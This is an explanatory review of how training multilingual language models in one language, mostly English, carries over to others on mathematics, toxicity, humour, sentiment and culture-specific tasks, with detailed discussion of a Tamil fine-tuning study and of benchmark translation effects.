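# Humour, sentiment and cultural meaning in multilingual language models: how far training in one language helps in another

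## What cross-lingual training is, and what makes a task subjective

A multilingual language model can read and write many languages, and training it in one often helps it in another. For example, a model trained to sort English film reviews into positive and negative will usually get better at sorting Spanish ones too. Cross-lingual training means training a model on examples in one or more languages in the hope of improving it in others. When task examples in one language improve a model's performance in another, researchers call the improvement cross-lingual transfer. This is useful because labelled examples are plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages.

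An algebra problem has the same answer in Helsinki and Chennai, but a joke that is funny in one city may not be funny in the other. Training in one language may therefore help less with jokes, insults and proverbs in another language than with equations. This is hard to test because "help less" can mean several things, and because people often say "subjective" when they mean "cultural".

### How one model comes to share its languages

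A model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it processes a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts missing or upcoming words well. A multilingual model uses the same internal numbers for every language. It also uses one shared vocabulary of word fragments, which has to be larger than a single-language model needs (Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues, 2024, *Multilingual Large Language Models*). The model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a representation of the text, which is a long list of numbers. If a Finnish sentence and its English translation have similar representations, whatever the model later learns to do with the English sentence will tend to work on the Finnish one.

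One might expect a model to need translations before its languages line up. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models from scratch on 200 billion word fragments of English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up between 0 and 5 percent of the text. By the end of training the percentage made almost no difference. All four models had partly shared representations in their middle layers, and around the fifteenth of 24 layers close to 60 percent of the neurons gave almost no clue to which language was coming in. (The zero-percent model did see text from the same translation collections, as a control for subject matter, but not in pairs.)

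Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, in models trained on five languages. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the activity that falls on each language. The score is zero for a feature that fires for only one language and highest for one that fires equally for all five. In the twelve-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese showed the same pattern, so the shared features do not depend on English. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that in Claude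 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active when users asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did.

The sharing is only partial, and it varies with how similar two languages are and how many word fragments they have in common, according to the review of earlier work in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). It can also leave traces of one language in another. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages, and measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts such as red against white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the English concepts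 more than changing the random seed did. They give the example of *wedding dress*, which a bilingual model may place differently between red and white than an English-only model does. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown, but an effect of this kind would matter for cultural tasks and not for arithmetic.

### Three training set-ups

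Pretraining gives a model general ability. Fine-tuning then trains it much more briefly on examples of a particular task, usually with the right answers attached. Zero-shot cross-lingual testing checks how the fine-tuned model performs in a language in which it has had no task examples. *A cost-benefit analysis of cross-lingual transfer methods* (2021) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on English questions and answers and then tested directly in Portuguese or German. "Zero-shot" also describes a model that has had no task examples in any language and works from an instruction alone.

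The language of the training examples is the source language, and the language of the test is the target language. A researcher can fine-tune on source-language examples, target-language examples, or a mixture. *XTREME* (2020), a collection of multilingual tests, made an early comparison of these options. Target-language data generally gave better results where they existed, but on the harder question-answering tasks a large English set worked better than 1,000 target-language examples. Researchers who have no target-language examples often make some by machine translation, which is cheap but introduces oddities. *XTREME-R* (2021), the successor to *XTREME*, used a mixture of English examples and their translations into all the other languages. English is the default source more from habit than evidence. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (Turc, Lee and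 colleagues, 2021) found that German and Russian often transferred better.

Which set-up works better depends a good deal on the target language. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one base model on either 20,000 worked solutions in English or 1,000 translated into the target language, then had each copy reason in the target language. On a broad knowledge-and-reasoning test in French, the copy trained on English solutions scored 66.2 percent and the copy trained on French ones scored 59.5. In Telugu, the English-trained copy scored 15.5 percent and the Telugu-trained copy scored 34.0.

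Adding a language to a training mixture usually also adds data, so their effects are hard to separate. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separated them. Training on a set of English mathematics problems gave an average accuracy of 54.24 percent over eleven languages. Adding the same problems in Russian raised it to 57.87 percent, while adding an equal number of new English problems instead raised it to 55.82 percent. Extra data alone therefore accounted for more than two fifths of the apparent benefit of adding Russian.

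### Measuring what carries over

The gain from cross-lingual training is a difference between two scores on the same target-language test:

G = S(with source-language task data) − S(without)

A gain of 12 points may be nearly all that anyone could have hoped for, or very little. To tell, divide it by the gain that target-language data would have brought from the same untrained starting point:

share of the gain recovered = G / [S(with target-language task data) − S(without)]

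In an invented example, a model scores 50 out of 100 on a Danish sarcasm test before any sarcasm training. One copy scores 62 after fine-tuning on 5,000 English examples, and another scores 70 after fine-tuning on 5,000 Danish examples. English training adds 12 points and Danish training adds 20, so English training recovers 12/20, or 0.6, of the Danish gain. On a Danish mathematics test, the same model starts at 80 and reaches 86 with English examples and 90 with Danish ones. The English gain is only 6 points, but the share recovered is again 0.6. The English gains differ only because the model had less room to improve in mathematics, so comparing them alone would wrongly suggest that mathematics transfers half as well as sarcasm.

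The share has weaknesses too. If Danish examples add only 2 points and English ones add 1, a chance difference of one point in the English result moves the share from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The comparison is fair only if both copies were trained on the same amount of data, so a share can't be calculated from the French and Telugu figures above. The gain can also be negative. In *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of euphemisms, a multilingual model scored 0.72 in Turkish before fine-tuning and 0.68 after fine-tuning on English euphemisms whose meanings overlap with Turkish ones.

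Published "transfer ratios" often use a different denominator. Yang and colleagues divide the percentage improvement in a language the model was not trained on by the percentage improvement in the training language. If the English examples in the sarcasm case also raised the English score from 60 to 75, a 25 percent improvement against 24 percent in Danish, the ratio would be 0.96. The experiment would look almost perfect by this ratio but mediocre by the share recovered. The ratio shows whether Danish kept pace with English, while the share recovered shows how far English examples can stand in for Danish ones.

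### Subjective tasks and culture-specific items

A task is subjective if its correct answer depends on people's judgement, so that competent annotators (the people who label the examples) can disagree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, define subjective tasks as those where people hold diverse valid beliefs about the right label. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, describe them as having several plausible labels rather than one true one, and separate causes of disagreement that look the same in the recorded labels. Sometimes annotators lack context, as when they can't judge a post containing a reclaimed slur without knowing who wrote it. Sometimes the text is clear and readers still disagree, for example over whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech. Sometimes an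 annotator makes a mistake. One dataset can contain both errors and legitimate differences, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes.

Surveys tend to define subjective tasks more broadly. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes sentiment, emotion, sarcasm, humour, stance, metaphor, intent and aesthetic quality. These all require more than literal reading, but that is not quite the same as being subjective. For example, "a rollercoaster of emotions" is a metaphor, but few readers would disagree about what it means.

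A culture-specific item is a test item that nobody can answer without the knowledge or conventions of a particular community. Annotators for *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) recorded an item as needing cultural knowledge only if the answer depended on it, not if the text just mentioned a custom. *Global MMLU* (2024), a multilingual exam-style benchmark, uses much the same criterion and counts geographic and dialect knowledge separately. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) also asks annotators whether a question requires local knowledge, and lets them answer "unsure".

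A task can be subjective, culture-specific or both. Judging a joke about a local politician is usually both. "How many of Siena's districts enter a horse in each running of the Palio?" is culture-specific but not subjective, because the answer is always ten. Rating the product review "The kettle is slow, but it looks nice on the counter" is subjective, since one careful annotator would give it three stars and another four. It need not be culture-specific, because neither annotator needs to know anything about a particular community.

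Other questions have a right answer that depends on the reader's country but is not a matter of opinion. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses measurement units, where a temperature should be given in Celsius to one user and in Fahrenheit to another. The study's human check covered only the units, because its more subjective questions had no true answer to check against.

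### F1 and annotator agreement

Accuracy, the percentage of items a model gets right, misleads when one answer is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are jokes. A model that labels every comment a non-joke is 90 percent accurate. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining precision, the fraction of flagged comments that are jokes, with recall, the fraction of jokes that the model flags: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that flags 80 comments, 60 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67 for jokes. Its F1 for non-jokes, calculated the same way, is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.82, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The model that labels every comment a non-joke gets 0.47. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) used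 macro-F1 on 18 labelling tasks and found that the best models working from instructions alone trailed an old, small, fine-tuned model on 9 of the 17 tasks that allowed the comparison, so task examples are still useful.

Annotator agreement is how often people who label the same item give the same label. Raw percentages can overstate agreement, because people who mostly choose the common label will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Röttger and colleagues gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group was asked whether they personally found each post hateful. They agreed 73.9 percent of the time, but chance alone would give about 67 percent, so kappa was 0.20. The second group, which had detailed guidelines, agreed 93.7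 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third, which had a short definition and no guidelines, did no better than the first. Kappa therefore depends partly on the instructions, not only on the posts. Low values are common. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for GoEmotions, a well-known emotion dataset, and 0.46 for the hate-speech dataset HateXplain.

### Lower scores, smaller gains, uncertain gains

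People who say that models are "worse at humour in other languages" may be making any of three claims. One is that scores are lower outside English, which is well documented. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared models on the same test items in several languages. Jeffan-31B-1710 lost an average of 2.1 points relative to English. Ainvest-Decision-27B lost 4.8 on average, but 14.8 in Tamil and 2.1 in German.

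We can't tell from a gap like that whether the gain from training is smaller, because a model can start 15 points behind in Tamil and still improve there as much as anywhere. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-lingual transfer" in a broader sense, to mean how well a finished model carries its abilities across languages. Gaps are an unreliable measure of that too. The paper compares a 1-billion-parameter model with a 27-billion-parameter one from the same family. The larger model had a wider gap between English and other languages (6.4 points against 2.7), but on questions of equal difficulty for each model in English, it did better in the other languages than the small one. The small model's gap was narrow because it did poorly in every language. Across 20 models, recent ones did almost as well in other languages as in English on school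 mathematics and an exam-style reasoning test, but there was no such progress on recalling facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. None of the three tests requires a judgement of taste or tone.

The remaining claim is that gains from cross-lingual training are harder to measure on subjective tasks. Noisy labels can make a real improvement look smaller than it is, and some tasks, such as writing a joke, have no answer key. A small measured gain on a humour test could therefore mean that the model learned little, or that it learned a fair amount that the test did not detect.

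If gains on subjective tasks do turn out smaller, these are the candidate explanations, and more than one may hold at once:

- Labels may differ between cultures, so that a model trained on one community's judgements learns the wrong answers for another.
- The model may lack cultural knowledge that the target-language items require and that examples from elsewhere do not supply.
- The meaning may be tied to the form of words, as in a pun, so that little of it survives in another language.
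- The labels may be noisy, in training, in testing or in both.
- The training data may simply be poor: too few examples, bad translations, or texts unlike those in the test.

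## One training recipe, four tasks: what English data did for Tamil

The cleanest test of whether subjective tasks gain less from English training would change only the task and keep the model, the amount of data and the training method the same. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (November 2026), by Mingzhe Du, Thong Thanh Nguyen and colleagues, came close to this. They trained a model on English examples of four tasks and tested it in Tamil. Its accuracy rose by 29 points in mathematics and by 21 points in deciding when to use a software tool, but did not rise in judging toxicity. The rest of the paper gives several reasons not to conclude from this that objective skills carry over from English to Tamil and judgements do not.

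### Decision models and parallel items

The study is about decision models, language models fine-tuned to choose among options instead of writing text. A decision model receives a text, a question about it and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Typical jobs are sorting requests into one of sixty intents, flagging abusive messages and rating anger on a four-level scale (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026, *XDecideBench*). Software then acts on the probabilities, for instance by accepting answers with high probabilities and sending the rest to a person. Since every task becomes multiple choice, the same training and scoring can be used for tasks as different as solving algebra problems and detecting insults. The format excludes tasks that involve writing, such as making up a joke.

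Du and colleagues tested 25 of the 27 open-weight models ranked highest on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. They used 17 types of task in 14 languages, with at most 100 items per benchmark in each language. Of the 25 models, 13 descend from the base model Gemma 4, eight from Qwen3.8 and two from Qwen3.5. The other two combine a Gemma with a Qwen.

A model may score lower on a Tamil exam than on an English one simply because the Tamil exam is harder. Du and colleagues therefore compared languages only on parallel items, about 25,600 from 19 sets of tests. One set, XNLI, tests inference by asking whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *XNLI* (2018) used professional translations of English items instead of new items written in each language, because speakers of different languages might have different intuitions about how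 to write them.

For a subjective task, that variation is part of what one would like to measure. The study's sentiment tests consist mostly of items native to each language, so the comparison with English leaves them out. Any findings about subjective tasks therefore rest on the only two with parallel items, toxicity and the recognition of harmful requests, and the second is less clearly subjective.

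On the parallel items, all 25 models were less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, with the smallest gap in Malay (1.6 points) and the largest in Tamil (7.8). The models' confidence fell only half as much. When the confidence threshold was set so that 95 percent of accepted answers were right in English, only 90 percent were right in Tamil.

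### English examples, Tamil answers

These finished models differ in base, data and training method all at once, so Du and colleagues also ran 81 fine-tuning experiments. The most relevant one here used Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model with poor Tamil. Before fine-tuning, it scored 21.4 points lower in Tamil than in English on parallel items. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, in one pass through the training data.

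Each version of the model trained on 24,000 items. The basic version used English examples of ten task types, including inference, sentiment, topic and intent, but no examples of mathematics, tool use, retrieval or toxicity. A second version also included English examples of those four tasks. Du and colleagues then repeated both versions, replacing 2,000 of the English items with Tamil items from other tasks, so no version trained on Tamil examples of the four. Each figure below is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

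| Tamil accuracy (%) | No examples of the task | No examples of the task, some Tamil from other tasks | English examples of the task | English examples of the task, some Tamil from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.7 | 54.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| When to call a tool | 70.7 | 69.0 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Retrieval relevance | 93.7 | 94.3 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| Toxicity | 52.7 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 53.8 |

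Training on English examples raised the model's Tamil mathematics score by 28.6 points. Nobody trained the model on Tamil mathematics, so we can't calculate exactly what share of the gain from Tamil examples the English ones produced, only a minimum. Tamil examples could have added at most 44.3 points, because the score started at 55.7 out of 100. English examples therefore produced at least 65 percent of the gain that Tamil examples would have. The minimum for tool use is 70 percent, and both results are strong for a model that handles Tamil badly.

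Some of this transfer may come from practice at answering arithmetic problems under the test's conditions, where the model had to pick an option immediately, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The training and test items were also similar. The mathematics training data came from GSM8K, a collection of English school problems, and the multilingual test consists of translated GSM8K problems. The tool-use training examples and tests both came from the When2Call dataset.

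The two tasks that did not improve had no such match between training and test data. For retrieval relevance (judging whether a passage answers a query), the model was trained on English web searches from MS MARCO and tested on a set built from the reading-comprehension dataset Belebele. For toxicity, it was trained on the Davidson dataset, a collection of English tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The main parallel test for toxicity was RTP-LX, which uses the openings of web texts. Only the tasks with matched data improved, but four tasks are too few to tell whether the match or some other difference between the tasks explains the result.

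The retrieval results count against the subjective/objective reading. Judging whether a passage answers a question is less subjective than judging whether a remark is toxic, yet Tamil retrieval fell by 26.7 points while English retrieval stayed within 3 points of its earlier score. Du and colleagues conclude that training on English alone can damage a skill that already works in another language, but they do not identify the mechanism. The model may have learned a shortcut that works on English queries and passages but fails on Tamil ones. Adding Tamil items from other tasks recovered only 5 of the lost points, which is about how much the runs varied.

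The extra Tamil items did help on the tasks they came from, raising Tamil accuracy by 8 to 10 points, but mathematics and tool use hardly changed. English examples mainly taught the model the task, and Tamil examples mainly improved its handling of Tamil. Which tasks the Tamil items came from made little difference to the model's overall Tamil deficit, which was 13.9 points with 4,000 items from intent and topic tasks and 13.2 with 4,000 from inference and causal reasoning.

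This evidence comes from only one base model and one target language, but Šuppa and Kopčan also found broad transfer. They compared three decision models with their base models in twelve languages. The developers' training data, where documented, are mostly English, yet the decision models beat their base models by 8 to 18 points in every language. On fresh items, the gain was 4.8 points larger in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu than in six languages with far more text on the web. Training removed a similar share of the base models' errors in both groups, so the weaker languages probably gained more because the base models made more errors in them. The tasks covered intent, inference, reading and exam knowledge, so we can't draw conclusions about matters of taste from these results.

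### Why toxicity did not improve

Du and colleagues report that the English toxicity examples did not move accuracy in either language. The model did not improve in English, so the experiment can't show whether an improvement would have carried over to Tamil. The fall in Tamil from 52.7 to 50.2 is not evidence of harm, because a change of that size means little with so few test items.

Something seems to be wrong with either the data or the labels. The 25 finished models averaged only 56.6 percent on the English version of RTP-LX, the lowest English score in the comparison. The next lowest, on a logic test, was 73.4 percent. Models can do much better on cases that people wrote to have definite answers. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 98.7 percent of such hate-speech cases in English and 93.3 percent in Tamil (hate speech has its own section below). These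 scores show that a language model can handle both Tamil and toxicity.

RTP-LX is an awkward test for comparing languages. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), people adapted its prompts to each language instead of translating them literally, and native speakers labelled them. For each language or regional variety, Šuppa and Kopčan compared the median rating of three local annotators on a five-level toxicity scale with the English median for the same item. The medians differed in 4,016 of 7,400 comparisons, or 54 percent. Agreement ranged from 23 percent in Slovak to 58 percent in Brazilian Portuguese, and local annotators rated the texts slightly less toxic on average than English speakers did.

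A model that gave the same verdict on a text in every language would therefore be marked right in one language and wrong in another. It is unclear how much of the disagreement is cultural, because two panels of three English speakers would also disagree on many items, and the dataset has no second English panel for comparison. The panels agreed more on narrower questions (98 percent on self-harm and 86 percent on violence), though that may be partly because most texts contain neither.

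Cultural disagreement over labels can't explain much of the Tamil result, however. RTP-LX has no Tamil version, so Du and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra translate the English prompts and kept the English labels. On those items, both the training labels and the test labels came from English speakers, and the model still did not improve. Cultural disagreement could matter for the other Tamil material in the suite, which includes a separate collection of Tamil hate speech. For the translated items, mismatched data and noisy labels are more likely explanations.

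### Which tasks lose most outside English

The scores of the 25 finished models can be compared across languages on many more tasks. For ten of the 19 parallel test sets, the table gives the models' average accuracy in English and how much it differed in the other languages. These differences are in final scores, not in how much the models gained from training.

| Task (test set) | English accuracy (%) | Change in other languages (points) | Non-English items written or translated by people (%) |
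|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 91.1 | −9.8 | 77 |
| Subject knowledge (MMLU) | 91.7 | −8.3 | 76 |
| Toxicity (RTP-LX) | 56.6 | −6.1 | 85 |
| Intent detection (MASSIVE) | 92.2 | −5.5 | 100 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 98.8 | −4.7 | 100 |
| Harmful requests (PolyGuardPrompts) | 90.8 | −4.7 | 0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 91.4 | −1.3 | 70 |
| Retrieval relevance (BelebeleRetrieval) | 96.6 | −0.6 | 100 |
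| When to call a tool (When2Call) | 87.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 89.3 | −0.1 | 100 |

Subjectivity does not decide the order of the losses. Subject knowledge, which is tested with exam questions that have textbook answers, loses more than toxicity does. Topic classification calls for some judgement and loses almost nothing. The three tests of harmful requests lose 4.7, 3.5 and 1.1 points, so losses vary a good deal even among tests of one kind of judgement.

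Toxicity's place near the top is also uncertain. Its average loss includes drops of 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. Šuppa and Kopčan list Swahili as one of two versions of RTP-LX that do not align with the English items, so the Swahili drop may come from comparing different texts. Without Swahili, the average toxicity loss is about 3.5 points, less than the loss for intent detection or reading comprehension.

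Du and colleagues suggest a different distinction, that translation preserves what a text is about but not what it implies. A topic label can stay correct when several words are badly translated, but one wrong word can reverse an inference. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) gives an example from the Urdu part of XNLI. The English item pairs "a pretty scary day" with the statement that it was a relaxing day, which is a contradiction. The Urdu version translates "pretty scary" as "beautiful", which removes the contradiction, but the item is still labelled as one.

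A task's dependence on detail fits the results for inference and topic classification well. It fits mathematics badly, because mathematics loses little even though one wrong number ruins a problem. It also doesn't account for subject knowledge, where the model may have trouble recalling facts in a language it has seen little of. The ranking probably has several causes.

Task differences also disappear from view if one averages over them. Du and colleagues took each model's average loss in each of the 13 other languages, which gives 325 figures, and asked what accounted for the variation. Language explained 60 percent and the base model 34 percent. Differences between models built on the same base explained only 3 percent. All eight Qwen3.8 models lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, and none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7. One developer's Qwen-based model lost 15 points in Tamil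 while the same developer's Gemma-based model lost 3. The untuned bases already differed in this way, so most of the weakness came from pretraining. (The finished Qwen3.5 models are an exception, since their developers somehow removed most of a 16-point Tamil deficit. The study's own training runs never got it below 9.6.)

Which tasks transfer best depends heavily on the target language. When Du and colleagues kept the test sets separate, the test set explained 24 percent of the variation, language 13 percent, and the combination of the two a further 35 percent, because the tasks that lose the most points differ between languages. In Tamil, models lost an average of 20 points in knowledge and 5 in safety (toxicity and harmful requests), compared with 13 and 15 in Swahili.

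### Who translated the test

Another difference between the Swahili and Tamil safety figures is that people produced the Swahili toxicity items and GPT-6 Astra produced the Tamil ones. Across all the parallel items, models lost 4.1 points on human translations and only 0.6 on the ones Du and colleagues made with GPT-6 Astra. Those averages mix different tasks and languages, so the team also tested all 25 models on the same XNLI and Belebele items in English, in the published human translation and in a new translation by GPT-6 Astra.

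The models scored higher on the machine translations than on the human ones in all 23 combinations of test and language, and in 12 the difference was larger than chance would explain. On XNLI, average accuracy was 91.2 percent in English, 81.2 on the human translations and 87.1 on the machine translations. Using machine translations instead of human ones therefore closed 59 percent of the gap with English on XNLI and about three quarters of the gap on Belebele. The effect was tiny in German and large in Tamil, where reading comprehension scores rose from 83.5 to 92.6 percent.

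Du and colleagues conclude that tests translated by language models understate the gap. They think such translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier than text written or translated by a person. A Tamil test built this way could show a gap of 6 points where a human translation would have shown 15.

Faulty human translations could produce the same numbers by making the gap look too big, and there is good evidence that many of XNLI's are faulty. Agrawal and colleagues asked native speakers to relabel 200 items in each of several versions. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5 percent of the English items, but only 66.5 percent of the human-translated Hindi items and 80 percent of the Hindi items from Google Translate. If a third of the Hindi items no longer fit their answers, a model that understands Hindi perfectly will still score badly. *Translation Artifacts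 in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* had already argued in 2020 that XNLI exaggerated the gap between languages.

XNLI's translators handled the two sentences of an item separately, so a word that appeared in both could be translated differently in each. Lin, Liu and Li (2026) note in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* that this reduces the overlap between the sentences. GPT-6 Astra translated both sentences together, with an instruction to keep names and terms consistent. Some of its advantage on XNLI may also come from that instruction, which a human translator could have followed just as well.

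Machine translation loses nearly all its advantage when human translations are closely checked. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) uses 25 questions from PISA, the international school assessment, in official translations into 43 languages. Replacing these with machine translations raised a Claude model's accuracy from 92.3 to 92.8 percent and a GPT model's from 89.5 to 90.1 percent. This supports faulty human translation as the explanation for the larger advantage elsewhere, but the test is small and includes neither Tamil nor Swahili, the languages with the largest losses in the Du study.

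Machine translations aren't always easier for models, either. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that errors in machine-translated benchmarks lower accuracy, even after allowing for which questions models get right in English. Du and colleagues' models lost 5.3 points on older machine translations made by the datasets' creators, a larger drop than on human translations. A good translation by a strong model seems to raise scores both by avoiding mistakes and by staying close to the English, and the paired check can't separate the two effects. No native speaker reviewed the GPT-6 Astra translations, though a review would have helped.

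The tasks are hard to compare because their translations come from different sources. On a paraphrase test, scores fell by 2.0 to 8.7 points in the four languages with human translations, and by at most 1.5 points in the nine that GPT-6 Astra translated. GPT-6 Astra also produced all the Tamil in the tool-use test, where training on English examples raised accuracy to 91.3 percent. The gain is a fair comparison because the test items were the same before and after training, but the model may be less accurate on requests that Tamil speakers wrote themselves.

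## Reasoning training in English: mathematics against cultural common sense

In the Tamil experiment the model had to pick its answers immediately. Many current models write out intermediate steps first, and developers train them to do this mostly on English problems in mathematics and science. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) found that such training improved mathematics in all ten of the other languages tested. It helped much less with medical exam questions, and longer reasoning made the models worse at questions about food customs. The food questions were in English, so the decline was not a failure to transfer between languages.

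### A thousand English problems

Yong and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of multilingual models, on 1,000 English problems in mathematics and science. Each problem came with a long worked solution from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They then tested the models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that people had translated into ten languages. The models received no further training in those languages.

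The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 84.0 to 94.8 percent in English, and by 8.8 points on average in the other ten languages. Swahili gained more than English, rising from 54.0 to 66.8 percent, while Thai gained only 2.8 points. The other languages nearly kept pace with English, but we don't know what share of the possible gain they recovered, because nobody fine-tuned a matching model on Swahili solutions.

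The team also cut off the models' reasoning at different lengths, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Raising the limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 9.4 points in the languages other than English for the 14-billion-parameter version, but only 1.8 points for the smallest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

The fine-tuned models reason almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. In the four languages that Yong and colleagues examined, at least 92.5 percent of the sentences in the reasoning were purely English. In most of the rest, the model quoted a phrase from the question and then worked out its meaning. In a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, for example, it quoted the clause about the white fibre and discussed in English what "half" referred to. About two thirds of the English training solutions also quote phrases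 in this way, so the model seems to have learned to do this from them.

Reasoning in English works only if the model can understand the question. The 14-billion-parameter version, reasoning in English, solved 88.4 percent of the problems in French but 59.6 percent of the same problems in Swahili. Making the models reason in the language of the question did not help the weaker languages. The 32-billion-parameter version's average over Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai fell from 80.8 to 73.4 percent.

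### Exam questions in other subjects

Yong and colleagues then used *Global MMLU*, the translated exam benchmark, in seven languages. Raising the thinking limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 11.5 points in science and mathematics but only 3.2 in business. The medicine score rose from 73.0 to 73.8 percent at 4,000 tokens, then fell to 71.0 percent at 8,000.

The published medical scores for each language are all multiples of 1/36, which implies only 36 medical questions in each of the seven languages. The rise of 0.8 points is therefore about two answers out of 252, and the final score is about five answers below the starting one, so neither change means much. The science gain is about 37 answers out of 322, which is harder to put down to chance. Some of that gain may come from the 500-token limit, which can stop a calculation halfway but is less likely to affect a question that takes one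 sentence to answer, such as what a hormone does.

The simplest explanation for the difference between the subjects is that the training problems were about science. Subjectivity can't explain it, because the medical questions have textbook answers. Language can't explain it either, because fine-tuning lowered the base model's medical accuracy even in English and French, by up to nearly 10 percent (three or four questions out of 36), while it raised science accuracy in Swahili from 56.5 to 76.1 percent. English examples had likewise helped in Tamil only on tasks where the training and test data closely matched.

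### Food customs and life in Jakarta

Two of the tests in the study were cultural. FORK is a small set of English questions about food customs around the world, written to expose cultural assumptions in models. *COPAL-ID* (2023) is in Indonesian. Each item describes a situation and offers two plausible alternatives, one more likely than the other. Five Indonesians familiar with Jakarta wrote the items, each of which had to involve a local custom, a locally known name or term, or a nuance of the language. In an invented example, stalls selling sweet snacks fill a street every afternoon for a month, and the model must decide whether the more likely cause is Ramadan or a school holiday.

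Fine-tuning on the English science problems raised scores on both tests above the base model's. English training therefore helped on COPAL-ID, a culture-specific test originally written in another language. The gain may come simply from thinking before answering, which the base model was not trained to do at length.

Longer reasoning did not improve scores on COPAL-ID and substantially lowered them on FORK. Yong and colleagues call this overthinking. Longer reasoning can help a model catch an arithmetic mistake, but it cannot supply knowledge of a custom the model never learned, and it may lead the model to abandon a correct first answer.

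*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, suggests that the benefits of extended thinking don't divide simply between calculation and social understanding. Extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, because the model had time to reconsider an overly literal reading, but it hurt on questions about everyday physics, where the first intuition was sometimes right.

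### Whose culture the labels mean

*Global MMLU* should allow a neater comparison, because it marks which exam questions are culture-specific. At least three people reviewed each question in a sample of 2,850, with 50 from each of 57 subjects. A question counts as culture-specific if at least half of its reviewers said that answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. About 28 percent qualified, and the rest are labelled culture-agnostic.

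Yong and colleagues found no clear pattern in whether reasoning training helped culture-agnostic questions more than culture-specific ones. In science, both kinds improved about equally. In the humanities, most of the losses were on culture-specific questions, while in medicine most were on culture-agnostic ones. If cultural knowledge were the obstacle, the training should have helped the culture-agnostic questions more.

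This is weak evidence that culture makes no difference. With 36 medical questions per language, there are few of either kind to compare. Also, 86.5 percent of the culture tags were for Western culture, and about three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. A typical culture-specific question in the Swahili version is therefore about American history or law, which English training text covers very well. A model might answer such questions well and still know little about life in Tanzania.

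An older dataset, *mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024), does have separate questions for each of its eight languages. GPT-3.5 wrote the multiple-choice questions from ConceptNet, a multilingual network of everyday concepts. Some would not work in translation because their answer options would become identical. An English question asks how we make a cake and offers "roast", "broil", "grill", "toast" and "bake", which all become the same verb in Japanese. A Japanese question asks how an elderly person refers to himself, and its five options all translate into English as "me".

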